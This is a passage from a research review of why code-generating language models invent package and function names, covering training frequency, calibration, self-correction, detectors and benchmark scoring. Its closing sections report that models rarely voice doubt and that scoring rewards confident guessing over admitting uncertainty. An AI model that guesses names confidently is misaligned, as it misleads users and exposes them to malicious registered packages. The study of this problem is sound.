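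With those reservations, the theory predicts more errors in languages and subject areas where more of the relevant facts appear only once in the training data. The high rates for Rust would fit this prediction if models are trained on less Rust code. The theoretical minimum depends on the data, not the model's size. A larger model may get closer to that minimum, but it can't recall an arbitrary fact that its training text never contained.

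Facts missing from the training data might explain why models have to guess, but the theory is much less help in predicting which names they will invent. If names were completely arbitrary, a calibrated model would spread its guesses over many possibilities, and models from different companies would seldom agree on a wrong one. But Churilov's five models often invented the same names, which missing facts don't explain.

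## What training frequency predicts in practice

Code models make far more mistakes with functions that are rare in public code than with common ones. In the main test, GPT-4o wrote a valid call for 94 percent of the common functions and 39 percent of the rare ones. For general facts, experiments that remove documents and retrain a model show that frequency is at least part of the cause of errors. The evidence on package names is less direct, and frequency doesn't fully explain why models invent them.

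### Name counts, task counts and wrong strings

Training frequency can mean several things, and they don't all work in the same direction. In the earlier telemetry example, the right package was `@opentelemetry/sdk-node` and the model wrote `@opentelemetry/auto`. Three different counts might matter:

- **Name count:** how often `@opentelemetry/sdk-node` appears in the training text for any purpose.
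- **Task count:** how often it appears for the job in question, for instance in a file that also loads `NodeSDK`.
- **Wrong-string count:** how often the text contains `@opentelemetry/auto`, or the parts from which a model could build it.

A high name count should help a model reproduce the name, and a high task count should help it use the name at the right moment. A famous package with an obscure feature has a high name count but a low task count for that feature. A high wrong-string count should make errors more likely.

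The three counts tend to rise together. A large, popular family of packages gives a model many examples of the right names, but also many name parts it can combine into wrong ones. A study that measured only the name count could therefore find a weak effect even if all three counts mattered a lot.

### Function calls, from rare to common

The GPT-4o figures come from CloudAPIBench, a benchmark that Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues built for *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024). Each of its 622 Python tasks needs one particular function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. The prompt loads the packages, sets up the variables and ends with a comment describing the next step. The model then writes the call, always choosing the most probable next token.

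The team measured frequency in The Stack v2, one of the largest open collections of code for training models. For each function, they counted definitions and calls with the same name in the relevant files, then sorted the functions into three bands by frequency. The published percentages imply 267 tasks in the rarest band, 150 in the middle and 205 in the most common.

The researchers tested each call against a dummy function, which they built from the documentation to have the same required and optional arguments as the real one. A call is valid if its arguments fit the dummy. It is invalid if it leaves out a required argument or calls a different function.

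| Valid calls | 0–10 occurrences | 11–100 | 101 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.58% | 78.67% | 93.66% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 34.83% | 70.00% | 90.24% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 24.72% | 57.33% | 88.78% |
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 5.24% | 22.67% | 79.02% |

All 12 models in the study did worse with each step down in frequency. Size helped most in the middle frequency band, where DeepSeekCoder-33B beat the 1.3B version by 47 percentage points, compared with 30 points for rare functions and 11 for common ones. General coding skill was a poor predictor of performance on rare functions. GPT-4o scored 90 percent on HumanEval's short problems and DeepSeekCoder-33B scored 52 percent, but on rare functions GPT-4o was less than four points ahead.

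CloudAPIBench measures function calls, not package names. The prompt already loads the package, so the model never has to choose one. Some invalid calls use a real function that was the wrong choice, or the right function with the wrong arguments, rather than an invented function. Giving StarCoder2-3B the name of the right function raised its share of valid calls only from 42 to 53 percent, so wrong arguments probably caused many of the failures. Package names have no arguments, so errors in them may rise less steeply as the names become rarer.

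The rare functions also differ from the common ones in ways other than frequency. Some were rare because Amazon had only just released them, and a model may have finished training before they existed. Jain and colleagues chose varied functions within each band to limit the effect of differences in complexity, but this controls for complexity less well than matching rare and common functions of equal difficulty. The lowest band also mixes functions that never occur in The Stack v2 with functions that occur ten times, so the results don't isolate the effect of the first few occurrences.

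No later test appears to sort functions or packages by training count and include current models. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) sorts functions by date. Its version for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B has 1,670 tasks on 856 functions in 20 libraries. Of these functions, 688 are new since December 2023 and 168 have changed their arguments. Such a test covers functions that a model has hardly seen, but not the range between rare and common. *Tail-aware N-version Machine Learning Models for Reliable API Recommendation* (2026) divides functions by how often programmers use them. It suggests that models do worse on rare functions because training minimises the average error over all examples, and most examples are of common functions.

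### Functions that no public text contains

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a more extreme contrast in *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*. From an internal Huawei project, they took 100 calls to functions in third-party libraries and 100 calls to functions defined in the project itself. They had four older open models, from the CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder families, write the calls. On average, the models hallucinated 12.75 percent of the third-party calls and 85.25 percent of the calls to the project's own functions. These figures include misused functions and wrong arguments as well as invented functions.

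The researchers attribute the low third-party rate to how often those libraries appear in training data. But third-party libraries and private projects also differ in what the models could have known about them. The models saw only the snippet, and nobody can name a private project's functions without seeing its files.

The team's follow-up partly separates these explanations. When they put a list of valid functions in the prompt, the models still got 44 percent of project-specific calls wrong on average. Missing context therefore seems to explain about half of the failures. The rest might come from unfamiliarity with the functions or from difficulty choosing the right one from a list.

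One of the paper's examples suggests that familiar patterns contribute to the errors. The code needed to check whether a character in a simulation will react, and the right function was `willReact`. CodeLlama-7B wrote `getReact`. It had seen some similar code but not the file that defines the function. Java programmers usually start the name of a function that reads a value with `get`, so the model may have followed a pattern it had seen far more often than names starting with `will`.

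### Removing documents and retraining

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each trivia question. For a question about the city where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This is the equivalent of a task count. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000. Rare facts might be harder for reasons unrelated to frequency, so the researchers also changed the training text itself to check this.

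Counts of documents that mention only the subject or only the answer predicted accuracy overall, but not for questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. If the same is true of packages, a package's total number of mentions will do little to predict a model's accuracy on requests for which programmers have rarely used that package.

For the causal test, the team first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of English web pages. They then took 100 questions from each frequency band and deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any of those questions, which removed about 30 percent of C4. A second model of the same kind, trained on what was left, was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many such documents. Accuracy changed little on questions that had few, because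 the first model had already got most of those wrong.

The second model trained for 30 percent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, so the deleted facts don't account for the whole drop. The document counts are also rough. In a sample of 300 documents, 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained something relevant. The team also checked whether the questions about rare facts were harder, and found that people did best on them. But those people had the relevant text in front of them, so the check doesn't show how hard the facts are to remember.

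In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made much smaller changes to OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers publish the training data and versions saved during training. They looked for facts a model had learned between one saved version and the next. In the training text for that stretch, they replaced the documents that mention both halves of each fact, then repeated only that stretch of training.

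Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either half of a fact kept the models from learning the facts at all, but this changed 17 to 44 percent of the documents, compared with 0.5 to 5 percent in the earlier test. Moving the relevant documents earlier in training made the models learn the facts sooner. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in any of these tests.

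The team did not change the earlier training text, so some of the remaining knowledge may have come from there. Some may also have come from documents that connect the two halves of a pairing indirectly. For example, a model could learn what a package does from a discussion that never mentions the user's exact task. A direct count of pairings therefore measures a real cause but misses some of the text a model learns from.

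These experiments measured how often models answered correctly, not how often they invented something. A model that gets Dante's birthplace wrong will probably name another real city. Similarly, a low task count should make a wrong answer more likely, but some other factor is needed to make that answer an invented name.

### When a more common answer wins

A model can give a more familiar answer even when it has learned the right one. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to choose between the musicians Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question included Warner Bros. Records, which fits both men, and a fact that ruled out Clapton. The model chose Clapton, perhaps because the training text links him more strongly to the label.

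They describe such choices with a version of Bayes' rule. For two package names, it would look like this:

P(right | request) / P(wrong | request) = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [P(request | right) / P(request | wrong)]

The first ratio on the right-hand side compares how common the two names are overall, and the second compares how typical the request is of each. Suppose the right package appears in 1,000 files, 50 of which do the task, and a famous package appears in 100,000 files, 100 of which do it. The first ratio is 1/100 and the second is 0.05/0.001, or 50. Their product is 0.5, so the model should be twice as likely to name the famous package as the right one, even though the task is far more typical of the right one. This assumes that the model's probabilities follow the training counts, which Tong and colleagues also have to assume.

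To test the effect of frequency, they made up 50 pairs of people and some facts about them. They then trained three existing models further on this material, varying how much more often one of the shared facts appeared with one person than with the other. As the imbalance grew, each model shifted further towards the person who appeared more often with the fact. The shift, measured in log-probability per token, rose from 0.03 with no imbalance to 0.23 with the largest imbalance for Qwen2.5, from 0.00 to 0.06 for Llama-3.2, and from 0.01 to 0.56 for Ministral-3.

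This is good evidence that frequency can bias a model towards a wrong answer, though the training changed only the last four layers of each model and involved fictional people, not code. The effect also differed about tenfold between models, so the same imbalance in public code might cause many errors in one model and very few in another.

The formula explains how a famous package can displace the right one, but not how a model invents a name. An invented name has never appeared as a package, so its count is zero, and a model that only counted packages would never output it. The model may instead have combined parts of other names or seen the same string in a different role.

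### Invented names that appear in the training text

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to write Python programs for 1,085 Stack Overflow questions. They counted any package name the programs imported as invented if it was not on PyPI. For eight of the models, they then searched large text collections for each distinct invented name and found between 38 and 72 percent of the names, depending on the model.

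For five names per model, they also read some of the matching text. Some names belonged to a file inside a single project, a class or function inside another package, or a program in a different language. Others were packages that had fallen out of use, or packages listed on PyPI under a different name. Names in that last group are correct import names, so the method counted some valid code as invented, and those names would be expected to appear in the text.

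OLMo was the only one of the eight models whose developers had published its training data. Of its 73 invented names, 28 appeared in that data as exact strings and 45 (62 percent) did not. OLMo probably built most of those 45 from parts. For the Llama and GPT models, the team searched public collections of web pages, which may differ considerably from the models' training data.

The study also lacks a comparison group. Some of the invented names were placeholders or everyday words joined by an underscore, and any large collection of text will contain many of those. To show that a string's presence makes a model more likely to invent it, a researcher would need equally plausible names that the model did not produce. If those appeared in the text just as often, presence would not explain why the model invented the others. Ravichander and colleagues checked only whether a name appeared, not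 how often, so they can't show whether more frequent strings mislead models more.

Deleted packages provide another partial test, because their names were once correct and may survive in old code. Models produced only about 1 percent of the names on the list Spracklen and colleagues compiled. Clearly, models don't reproduce a name just because it once belonged to a real package. But most deleted packages were probably obscure, so this result doesn't rule out an effect from wrong strings that occur thousands of times.

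### Recent topics

The 2024 study also found that all 16 models invented Python packages at higher rates on its 2023 prompts than on its older ones. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite result, a rate 10 percent higher for older data. This is almost certainly a slip, because the figure, the summary and the rest of the passage all show higher rates for the recent prompts. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 10 percent is relative or in percentage points.

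Spracklen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the date when each model's training data ends. Churilov's newer tests suggest that something else also contributes. All five models again did worse on the 2023 prompts, for both Stack Overflow questions and synthetic tasks. Pooled over the models, the relative increase in the rate was 36 percent for the Stack Overflow questions and 14 percent for the synthetic tasks. These models came out nearly two years or more after the end of 2023, so their training text almost certainly covers that year.

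Frequency could still explain the gap, since people have had less time to write about newer packages, but the recent prompts may also cover harder topics. The older Stack Overflow set has the top questions from all the years before 2023, while the recent set has the top questions from a single year, which are likely to be more specialised. The recent synthetic tasks were based on packages that had only just entered the download rankings.

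### Sticking to well-known packages

In the 2024 study, models that named more distinct packages also tended to invent packages more often. The GPT models, which had the lowest invention rates, kept to a smaller set of well-known packages. This is what one would expect if seeing a package name often in training helps a model avoid errors. However, the count of distinct packages appears to include the invented ones. If so, part of the correlation is automatic, because each new invented name also raises that count.

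Other studies confirm that models prefer famous packages. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 tasks from BigCodeBench that didn't specify a library. Each model used 32 to 39 distinct libraries, close to the 34 in the benchmark's own solutions. A stronger sign of a preference is that models used NumPy for 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't need it. The prompts told the models to use an external library, which may have encouraged this, although the team found similar preferences with other wordings.

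The preference for popular libraries doesn't seem to depend on the age of the question. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that models recommended libraries of similar popularity for old and recent Stack Overflow questions. According to *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026), Gu and colleagues argue that models overlook less popular libraries that would do the same job.

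A model that falls back on NumPy may give poor advice, but it doesn't invent a package. The preference for famous packages should therefore reduce package hallucinations, especially for tasks that a famous package can handle. Consistent with this, Hillah and colleagues found no invented packages in 1,134 programs for BigCodeBench tasks. Many of those tasks name the library, though, so the models often had no need to recall it. The risk should be higher when a request clearly needs something specialised and no package familiar to the model would do.

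Frequency may also explain why larger models improve more in some programming languages than in others. Djire and colleagues tested two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder on requests for package lists:

| Share of packages that are invented | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 35.6% | 12.6% | −65% |
| JavaScript | 30.0% | 10.2% | −66% |
| Ruby | 40.8% | 24.4% | −40% |
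| Rust | 49.1% | 44.8% | −9% |

The training text probably contained much more Python and JavaScript than Rust, which would have given the larger model more material for learning about Python and JavaScript packages. The pattern resembles the one in CloudAPIBench, where extra size helped less with rare functions than with moderately common ones. The team didn't have counts for each language, so this explanation is a guess.

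### What frequency leaves unexplained

If several models start from the same pretraining, they have all seen each name equally often at that stage. *Importing Phantoms* allows this comparison for Llama 3.1 70B and its two offshoots, Dracarys and Nemotron. The table shows the share of their responses that contained an invented package:

| Model | JavaScript | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.4% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
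| Dracarys | 20.4% | 2.4% | 15.4% |
| Nemotron | 0.2% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

Python was the worst language for Llama and Nemotron and the best for Dracarys, so later training can reverse the ranking of languages regardless of the pretraining text. The reversal between JavaScript and Python from 2024 to 2026 therefore does not necessarily mean that models are now pretrained on a different mix of languages.

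The amount of training text in a language is a weak predictor of how often models invent packages in it, even within a single study. Five of the 11 models in *Importing Phantoms* invented packages less often in Rust than in Python, although they were probably trained on far more Python. In the Rust tests by Zheng and colleagues, models of very different sizes had similar rates, which would be surprising if the rates mainly depended on how many crate names each model had memorized.

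Related models also tend to invent different names, as seen in both the 2024 study and the two Claude models Churilov tested. This is only weak evidence against the frequency explanation, because if the right name is too rare for either of two models to have learned, both will make one up, and the two names may well differ. A more informative test would be whether related models fail on the same requests, even when they invent different names.

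All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names. The rarity of the correct names in training data doesn't explain this overlap. It might arise because the invented names themselves appear often in training data, or because package names follow shared patterns. These 104 names would therefore be the best place to look for an effect of wrong names in training data.

### The missing test

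There appears to be no published study that counts package names in an open training corpus and tests whether the counts predict invention. HALoGEN comes closest, but it checks only whether wrong names appear in the corpus.

Download counts are easier to get than training frequency, but they are a weak substitute for it. Installing one package also downloads the packages it depends on, so a package that many others use can have millions of downloads even though few programmers type its name. Automated build systems may download the same package on every run. Download counts also keep changing after a model's training ends.

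Download counts also don't show what people use a package for, so they can't replace a task count. They don't help with wrong names either, because a name that isn't in the registry has no downloads. If somebody registers an invented name, some of its downloads may result from the error itself, as may have happened with `huggingface-cli`.

Counts from an open corpus would probably work better, even for models whose training data is secret. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to the same trivia questions in five text collections. The rank correlations between collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that the questions were in an identical order. The correlations may be lower for package names, but the comparison would be easy to repeat with collections of code.

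A direct test could use a model with public training data, such as OLMo 2:

1. Choose several hundred packages whose name counts range from zero to many thousands. Keep packages with no mentions, one mention and a few mentions in separate groups, because the singleton theory is about this end of the range.
2. Write several requests for each package without naming it.
3. Collect a list of plausible wrong names from other models before running the test. Choosing them afterwards would bias the result towards strings that the model is already known to produce.
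4. Count the right names, their use for each task, and the wrong strings in the training text, after the removal of duplicates.
5. Run the requests and sort the answers into suitable packages, real but unsuitable packages, invented packages and answers without any package. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* counts any existing package as valid, which would hide the difference between the first two groups.

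The researcher could then fit a logistic regression, which relates the odds of an invention to several factors at once:

log-odds(invention) = a + b₁ log(1 + name count) + b₂ log(1 + task count) + b₃ log(1 + wrong-string count) + controls

If frequency has the expected effect, b₁ and b₂ will be negative and b₃ will be positive. If b₁ falls to about zero once the task count is included, total mentions matter only because popular packages also have more examples for each task.

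The first control is task difficulty, which the researcher could measure by giving the model the right package name and checking whether it can write working code. If it can't, the request is hard for reasons other than the name. The second is package age, since new packages have low counts in the training data but may also do newer, less familiar jobs. Comparing packages of the same age would separate the effect of frequency from that of age.

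The third control is how regular the name is. A model can easily guess a name that follows the pattern of related packages, even if the name never appeared in its training data. To estimate regularity, the researcher could give the names of related packages to a second model, trained before the package existed, and record the probability it assigns to the package's name.

For this test, the researcher would have to look for packages whose three counts differ, such as a famous package with an obscure feature, or two equally common packages of which only one belongs to a large family with similar names. A random sample would work poorly because all three counts would be high for the most popular packages.

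With OLMo 2, the researcher could then change the counts directly, as Nadkarni and colleagues did for general facts. The researcher could make one version of the training text without the passages that connect a package with its task, and another without the strings that resemble a wrong name. Repeating that stretch of training on each version would show which change affects the rate of invention. Each version would need several runs, because Nadkarni and colleagues found that even identical data gave slightly different models each time.

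## Whether models can tell that a name is doubtful

A model that has seen too little of a package to recall its name might still give some sign that it is guessing. When asked in a 2024 test, three of four models could distinguish real package names from invented ones more than 75 percent of the time. But when researchers had models correct their own answers, the effect ranged from cutting the rate of invented packages by more than half to doubling it.

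### Three signs of doubt

Researchers can look for doubt in three places:

- The probabilities of the name's tokens, which the software running a model can usually record.
- The model's answer to a direct question about whether the package exists.
- Agreement across repeated samples. A model that gives ten different names for the same request is probably guessing.

All three can mislead. A real package can get a low token probability when other packages would do the job equally well. Long names also tend to get lower probabilities than short ones, because a name's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. With a direct question, the model judges a name already in the prompt, which is a different task from producing one. Agreement shows only that the model is consistent, and a model can repeat the same wrong name.

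### How to measure calibration

Suppose a model states how confident it is that each of 200 packages exists, and a researcher then looks them all up:

| Stated confidence | Names | Names that exist | Share that exist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |
| 30% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 10 points |

The model is overconfident in the first and last groups. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

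(100/200) × 10 + (50/200) × 0 + (50/200) × 10 = 7.5 percentage points

To measure accuracy at spotting invented names, the researcher could count any confidence above 50 percent as a "yes". The model then accepts 150 names, of which 110 exist, and rejects 50, of which 40 don't exist. It is right about 110 plus 40, or 150, of the 200 names, which is 75 percent.

If the model's stated confidence had instead been 99, 98 and 1 percent for the same three groups, it would have accepted and rejected the same names. Its accuracy would still have been 75 percent, but its calibration error would have been almost 24 points. With 80, 60 and 20 percent, the calibration error would have been zero and the accuracy unchanged.

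A well-calibrated model can also be useless at spotting invented names. Of the 200 names, 120 exist, so a model that gave every name a 60 percent chance of existing would have no calibration error but would not distinguish real names from invented ones. The Brier score accounts for this failure. It measures the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the package exists, 0 if not), so lower is better. The model that gives every name 60 percent scores 0.24, compared with 0.18 for the one that stated 80, 60 and 20 percent.

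### Asking whether a package exists

Spracklen and colleagues drew random samples of real and invented names from the output of four models. They asked each model whether each name was a valid Python package, including names the other models had produced.

| Model | Own names: precision | Own names: recall | Others' names: precision | Others' names: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
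| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

For each kind of name, real or invented, precision is the share of a model's verdicts of that kind that are correct, and recall is the share of names of that kind that it identifies. The figures appear to be averages over the two kinds. CodeLlama called most names valid, so its recall must have been high for real names and low for invented ones, which is consistent with an average of 0.60.

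Spracklen and colleagues see a capacity for self-regulation in these results. But the models did about as well on package names from other models as on their own, so they probably had no special ability to spot their own mistakes. They may have accepted familiar names and rejected unfamiliar ones. That would work well here, because the real packages that models recommend are mostly well known, but it would work badly for rare packages, where models most need help. A harder test would mix obscure real packages with equally plausible fakes.

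Even an accuracy of 89 percent would produce many false alarms in ordinary use. GPT-4 Turbo invented about 36 of every 1,000 Python packages it named. If it judged 89 percent of each kind correctly, it would flag 32 of the 36 invented packages but also 106 of the 964 real ones, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right.

The test also recorded only yes-or-no answers, so it measured accuracy and not calibration.

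Models seldom express useful doubt unless someone asks. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of general questions, found that models hedged in 24.7 percent of wrong answers and 11.1 percent of right ones. The wording of an answer barely helped to separate right from wrong, scoring 0.56 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Letting models correct themselves

In self-refinement, a model reviews its own answer and writes a new one if it finds a problem. Spracklen and colleagues asked two models whether the packages they had just named were valid. If a model labeled a package invalid, it had to answer again without that package, up to five times. The rate of invented packages fell from 16.14 to 13.04 percent for DeepSeek 6.7B, but only from 26.28 to 25.51 percent for CodeLlama 7B. CodeLlama labeled most names valid, so it rarely had to revise its answer.

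DeepSeek improved less than its score on the earlier test would suggest. If it had judged 78 percent of both real and invented names correctly and deleted those it rejected, its rate would have fallen to about 5 percent. Instead it wrote a new answer each time, which could contain new invented names, including replacements for real packages it had wrongly rejected.

In Rust, Zheng and colleagues had three open models check their own crate names and try again up to three times. Error rates fell by 2.2 to 3.3 percentage points, from about 20 percent. But the prompt also told the models to write out the full path for anything from the standard library. Nearly half of the Rust errors were misplaced library modules, so that instruction may explain much of the improvement.

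Djire and colleagues tried self-refinement on eight small models in four languages. The rate of invented packages fell in 20 of the 32 combinations and rose in the other 12. Llama-3.1-8B improved most consistently, while DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B got worse in every language except Rust:

| Share of packages that are invented | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, default | 24.5% | 24.5% | 35.5% | 37.8% |
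| Llama-3.1-8B, self-refinement | 10.8% | 9.9% | 17.6% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, default | 12.6% | 10.2% | 24.4% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, self-refinement | 26.4% | 15.6% | 29.2% | 39.2% |

Self-refinement had helped a DeepSeek model of the same size in 2024, so the effect probably depends on how researchers word the review. Mistral 7B, which started with the lowest overall rate, also got worse in three of the four languages. Across all models and languages, self-refinement lowered the average rate from 29.7 to 25.6 percent. Always choosing the most probable token gave the same average without any review. That comparison is doubtful because the rates reported for Llama and DeepSeek 6.7B with this method are identical to their default rates in all four languages, which looks like a copying error.

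The models also named about half as many Python packages after reviewing their answers, 39,465 instead of 79,965. About 60,000 of the original names were real, so the review must have removed at least a third of the real suggestions along with many invented ones. When the same models wrote full programs, self-refinement increased the numbers of both real and invented packages, so a reduction in invented names in lists of recommendations may not carry over to code.

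### When every sample agrees

Checking for agreement across samples catches only invented names that change from one sample to the next. A tool that runs the same prompt ten times and flags any package appearing in fewer than five answers would catch the 39 percent of invented names that never reappeared in the 2024 reruns, but miss the 43 percent that reappeared every time. It would also flag real packages when a task has several good solutions and the model alternates between them.

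A retry has the same weakness. In Raj and Sahu's tests, 114 of 300 prompts failed because either an outside check flagged at least one package or the model gave no usable code. A second attempt at a higher temperature fixed 28 of these. The tool then passed 85 of the remaining prompts to Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from the same family, which solved only 14.

Raj and Sahu conclude that about 84 percent of the failures recurred, and recommend using a second model from a different family. But the larger model may have failed with different names, and some of the flags were wrong. Many of the prompts were also designed to make models invent packages, so any model might have struggled with them.

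A model from another company would also miss some invented names, because Churilov's five models invented many of the same ones. He did not compare their answers prompt by prompt, so it is unclear how often two models make the same mistake on the same request.

### Calibrating an outside detector

Hillah and colleagues built a detector that gives a probability instead of a simple warning. It bases the probability on registry information and does not use the model's own confidence.

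Each rule in the detector starts with an assumed record of successes and failures, which statisticians call a Beta prior. For a name missing from PyPI, the record is 98 correct warnings and 2 false ones, so the detector gives a 98 percent probability that the name is invented. For a recently registered package with no listed author, it is 3 correct and 7 false, or 30 percent. As people check the warnings, the detector adds the results. After s correct warnings and f false ones, the second rule gives:

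(3 + s) / (10 + s + f)

One false alarm would therefore lower it from 30 to 27 percent. The team chose the starting figures by judgement, and gave the weaker rule a shorter record so that new evidence would change its figure faster.

They tested the detector on programs that included 600 responses to deliberately difficult prompts, each asking for an obscure or invented library, and 244 of those responses contained an invented package. The missing-name rules raised 225 warnings with a stated confidence of about 97 percent, and 95.6 percent of those warnings were correct. The calibration error was 1.6 percentage points.

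This result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers also used PyPI to decide which names were invented, so the detector was mostly predicting the result of a check it had already run.

The rules for suspicious packages raised ten more warnings, each with a probability of 30 percent. All ten counted as false because the two packages involved exist on PyPI. By this measure, 30 percent was far too high, but the overall calibration error rose only to 2.9 points because these were just ten of 235 warnings. The measure also can't credit the detector for catching packages that somebody registered after models began inventing their names, which is what these rules are meant to do. Hillah and colleagues did not determine whether either package was malicious.

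### Signs inside the model

A model's internal activity might reveal doubt that its answers don't. Researchers can look for it with a sparse autoencoder, which splits this activity into many separate features, some of which match concepts people understand. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found features that respond almost only to names the model recognises, and others that respond almost only to names it doesn't. Strengthening a "known" feature during a question about a made-up athlete made the model more likely to invent an answer, so the feature appears to influence whether a model answers or declines to answer. *HalluSAE* (2026) also links individual features to particular kinds of error, such as confusing two entities.

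No published work appears to have tested such features on package names, which could be harder to classify than athletes' names. Invented package names often consist of familiar parts, and `@opentelemetry/auto` is also the beginning of a real name, which alone might make a "known" feature respond to it. If a feature did mark invented packages reliably, a tool could read it as soon as the model finished a name and look the package up before showing the code.

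*CoHalLo* (2025) uses a different method to look for hallucinations in code. It reconstructs a program's grammatical structure from the model's internal activity and compares the result with the actual structure. A mismatch suggests that the model has represented that part of the code incorrectly. The method may not help much with invented package names, because a line that loads one has the same structure as a line that loads a real package.

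### Requests that contain a false name

Users sometimes supply a wrong name themselves, perhaps because they misremember it or copied it from another model. To test how models respond, Djire and colleagues collected 1,000 nonexistent names each for Python and JavaScript, including altered versions of real names, and told models to install and use them. They reused these names for Ruby and Rust.

In the study's abstract, the rate of invented packages rises by up to 45 percentage points, but the detailed results show larger increases. Averaged over the four languages, the increase ranged from 20.6 points for Qwen 1.5B to 58.1 points for Gemma 4B. In JavaScript alone, Gemma's rate rose 74 points, from 14.6 to 88.6 percent. The ordinary prompts asked for different tasks, so the false names may not explain the whole difference.

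Dasu and colleagues found that larger and newer models also accept false names. The rates Hillah and colleagues report for their difficult prompts suggest the same. They imply that 24 of 100 programs from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained an invented package, compared with 45 from the much older CodeLlama 7B and 51 from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of those prompts named real but obscure libraries, so these figures don't measure how often models accept false names.

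Other tests found smaller effects. In *Importing Phantoms*, models invented packages nearly twice as often when the prompt requested a nonexistent one, though relatively few prompts did so. Llama-3.1-8B refused six of ten direct requests for false packages in Raj and Sahu's study. In tests by Djire and colleagues, 71 percent of the Python packages the same model named in response to false-name prompts did not exist. Ten prompts are too few to explain the difference, but the wording of a request probably matters a lot.

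Asking models to review their answers seemed to help more with these prompts than with ordinary ones. Self-refinement gave the lowest rate of any method in 13 of 32 combinations of model and language. The counts behind the rates show that this did not always mean fewer invented packages:

| Invented packages / all packages named | Default | Self-refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B, JavaScript | 1,692 / 1,909 (88.6%) | 567 / 1,828 (31.0%) |
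| Llama-3.1-8B, Python | 1,275 / 1,785 (71.4%) | 1,069 / 3,288 (32.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Rust | 1,205 / 2,456 (49.1%) | 1,537 / 4,771 (32.2%) |

When prompted to review its answer, Gemma dropped about two thirds of the invented packages. It must have had some ability to recognise them as doubtful, but it didn't use that ability until prompted. Llama mostly added real packages, which lowered the invented share. In Rust, it named more invented packages after the review than before.

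### Whether scoring rewards guessing

Even when models can recognise a doubtful name, they may not say so. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits doubt. Developers who train and select models for high scores may therefore end up with models that guess.

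A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If a wrong answer costs c points and the model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × c

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining to answer scores zero. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of three points, it should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising models for expressing doubt, because they think a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the benchmarks that reward guessing.

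The argument fits coding tests well. A program fails whether it leaves out a package it needs or loads an invented one, so guessing a name doesn't lower a model's score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists SWE-bench, a widely used test of software repair, among the benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, which could encourage guessing even without benchmarks.

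But a better scoring rule can help only if the model's confidence is roughly right. A model that is 95 percent sure of an invented name would still give it under a rule that requires 75 percent confidence. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) object to relying on later training, arguing that it mostly changes which answers a model prefers and leaves the knowledge behind its errors in place. They also say that self-criticism fails when a model is confidently wrong, though GPT-4 Turbo's results suggest that a model can sometimes reject a name it has just produced.

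Scoring also doesn't explain why models invent particular names, or why they invent any before the later stages of training. A greater willingness to decline isn't enough by itself to prevent invented names. Of the models Churilov tested, GPT-5.4-mini refused the most prompts, though some of those refusals were empty responses, and it still had the highest share of invented packages.

A developer could test the scoring explanation directly by training two copies of a model on the same coding tasks and penalising wrong package names in only one. Both copies would need a way to leave a name blank. If the penalty worked, the penalised copy would leave more blanks where the other invented names, without withholding many names it would have got right.

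### What a wrong name shows about confidence

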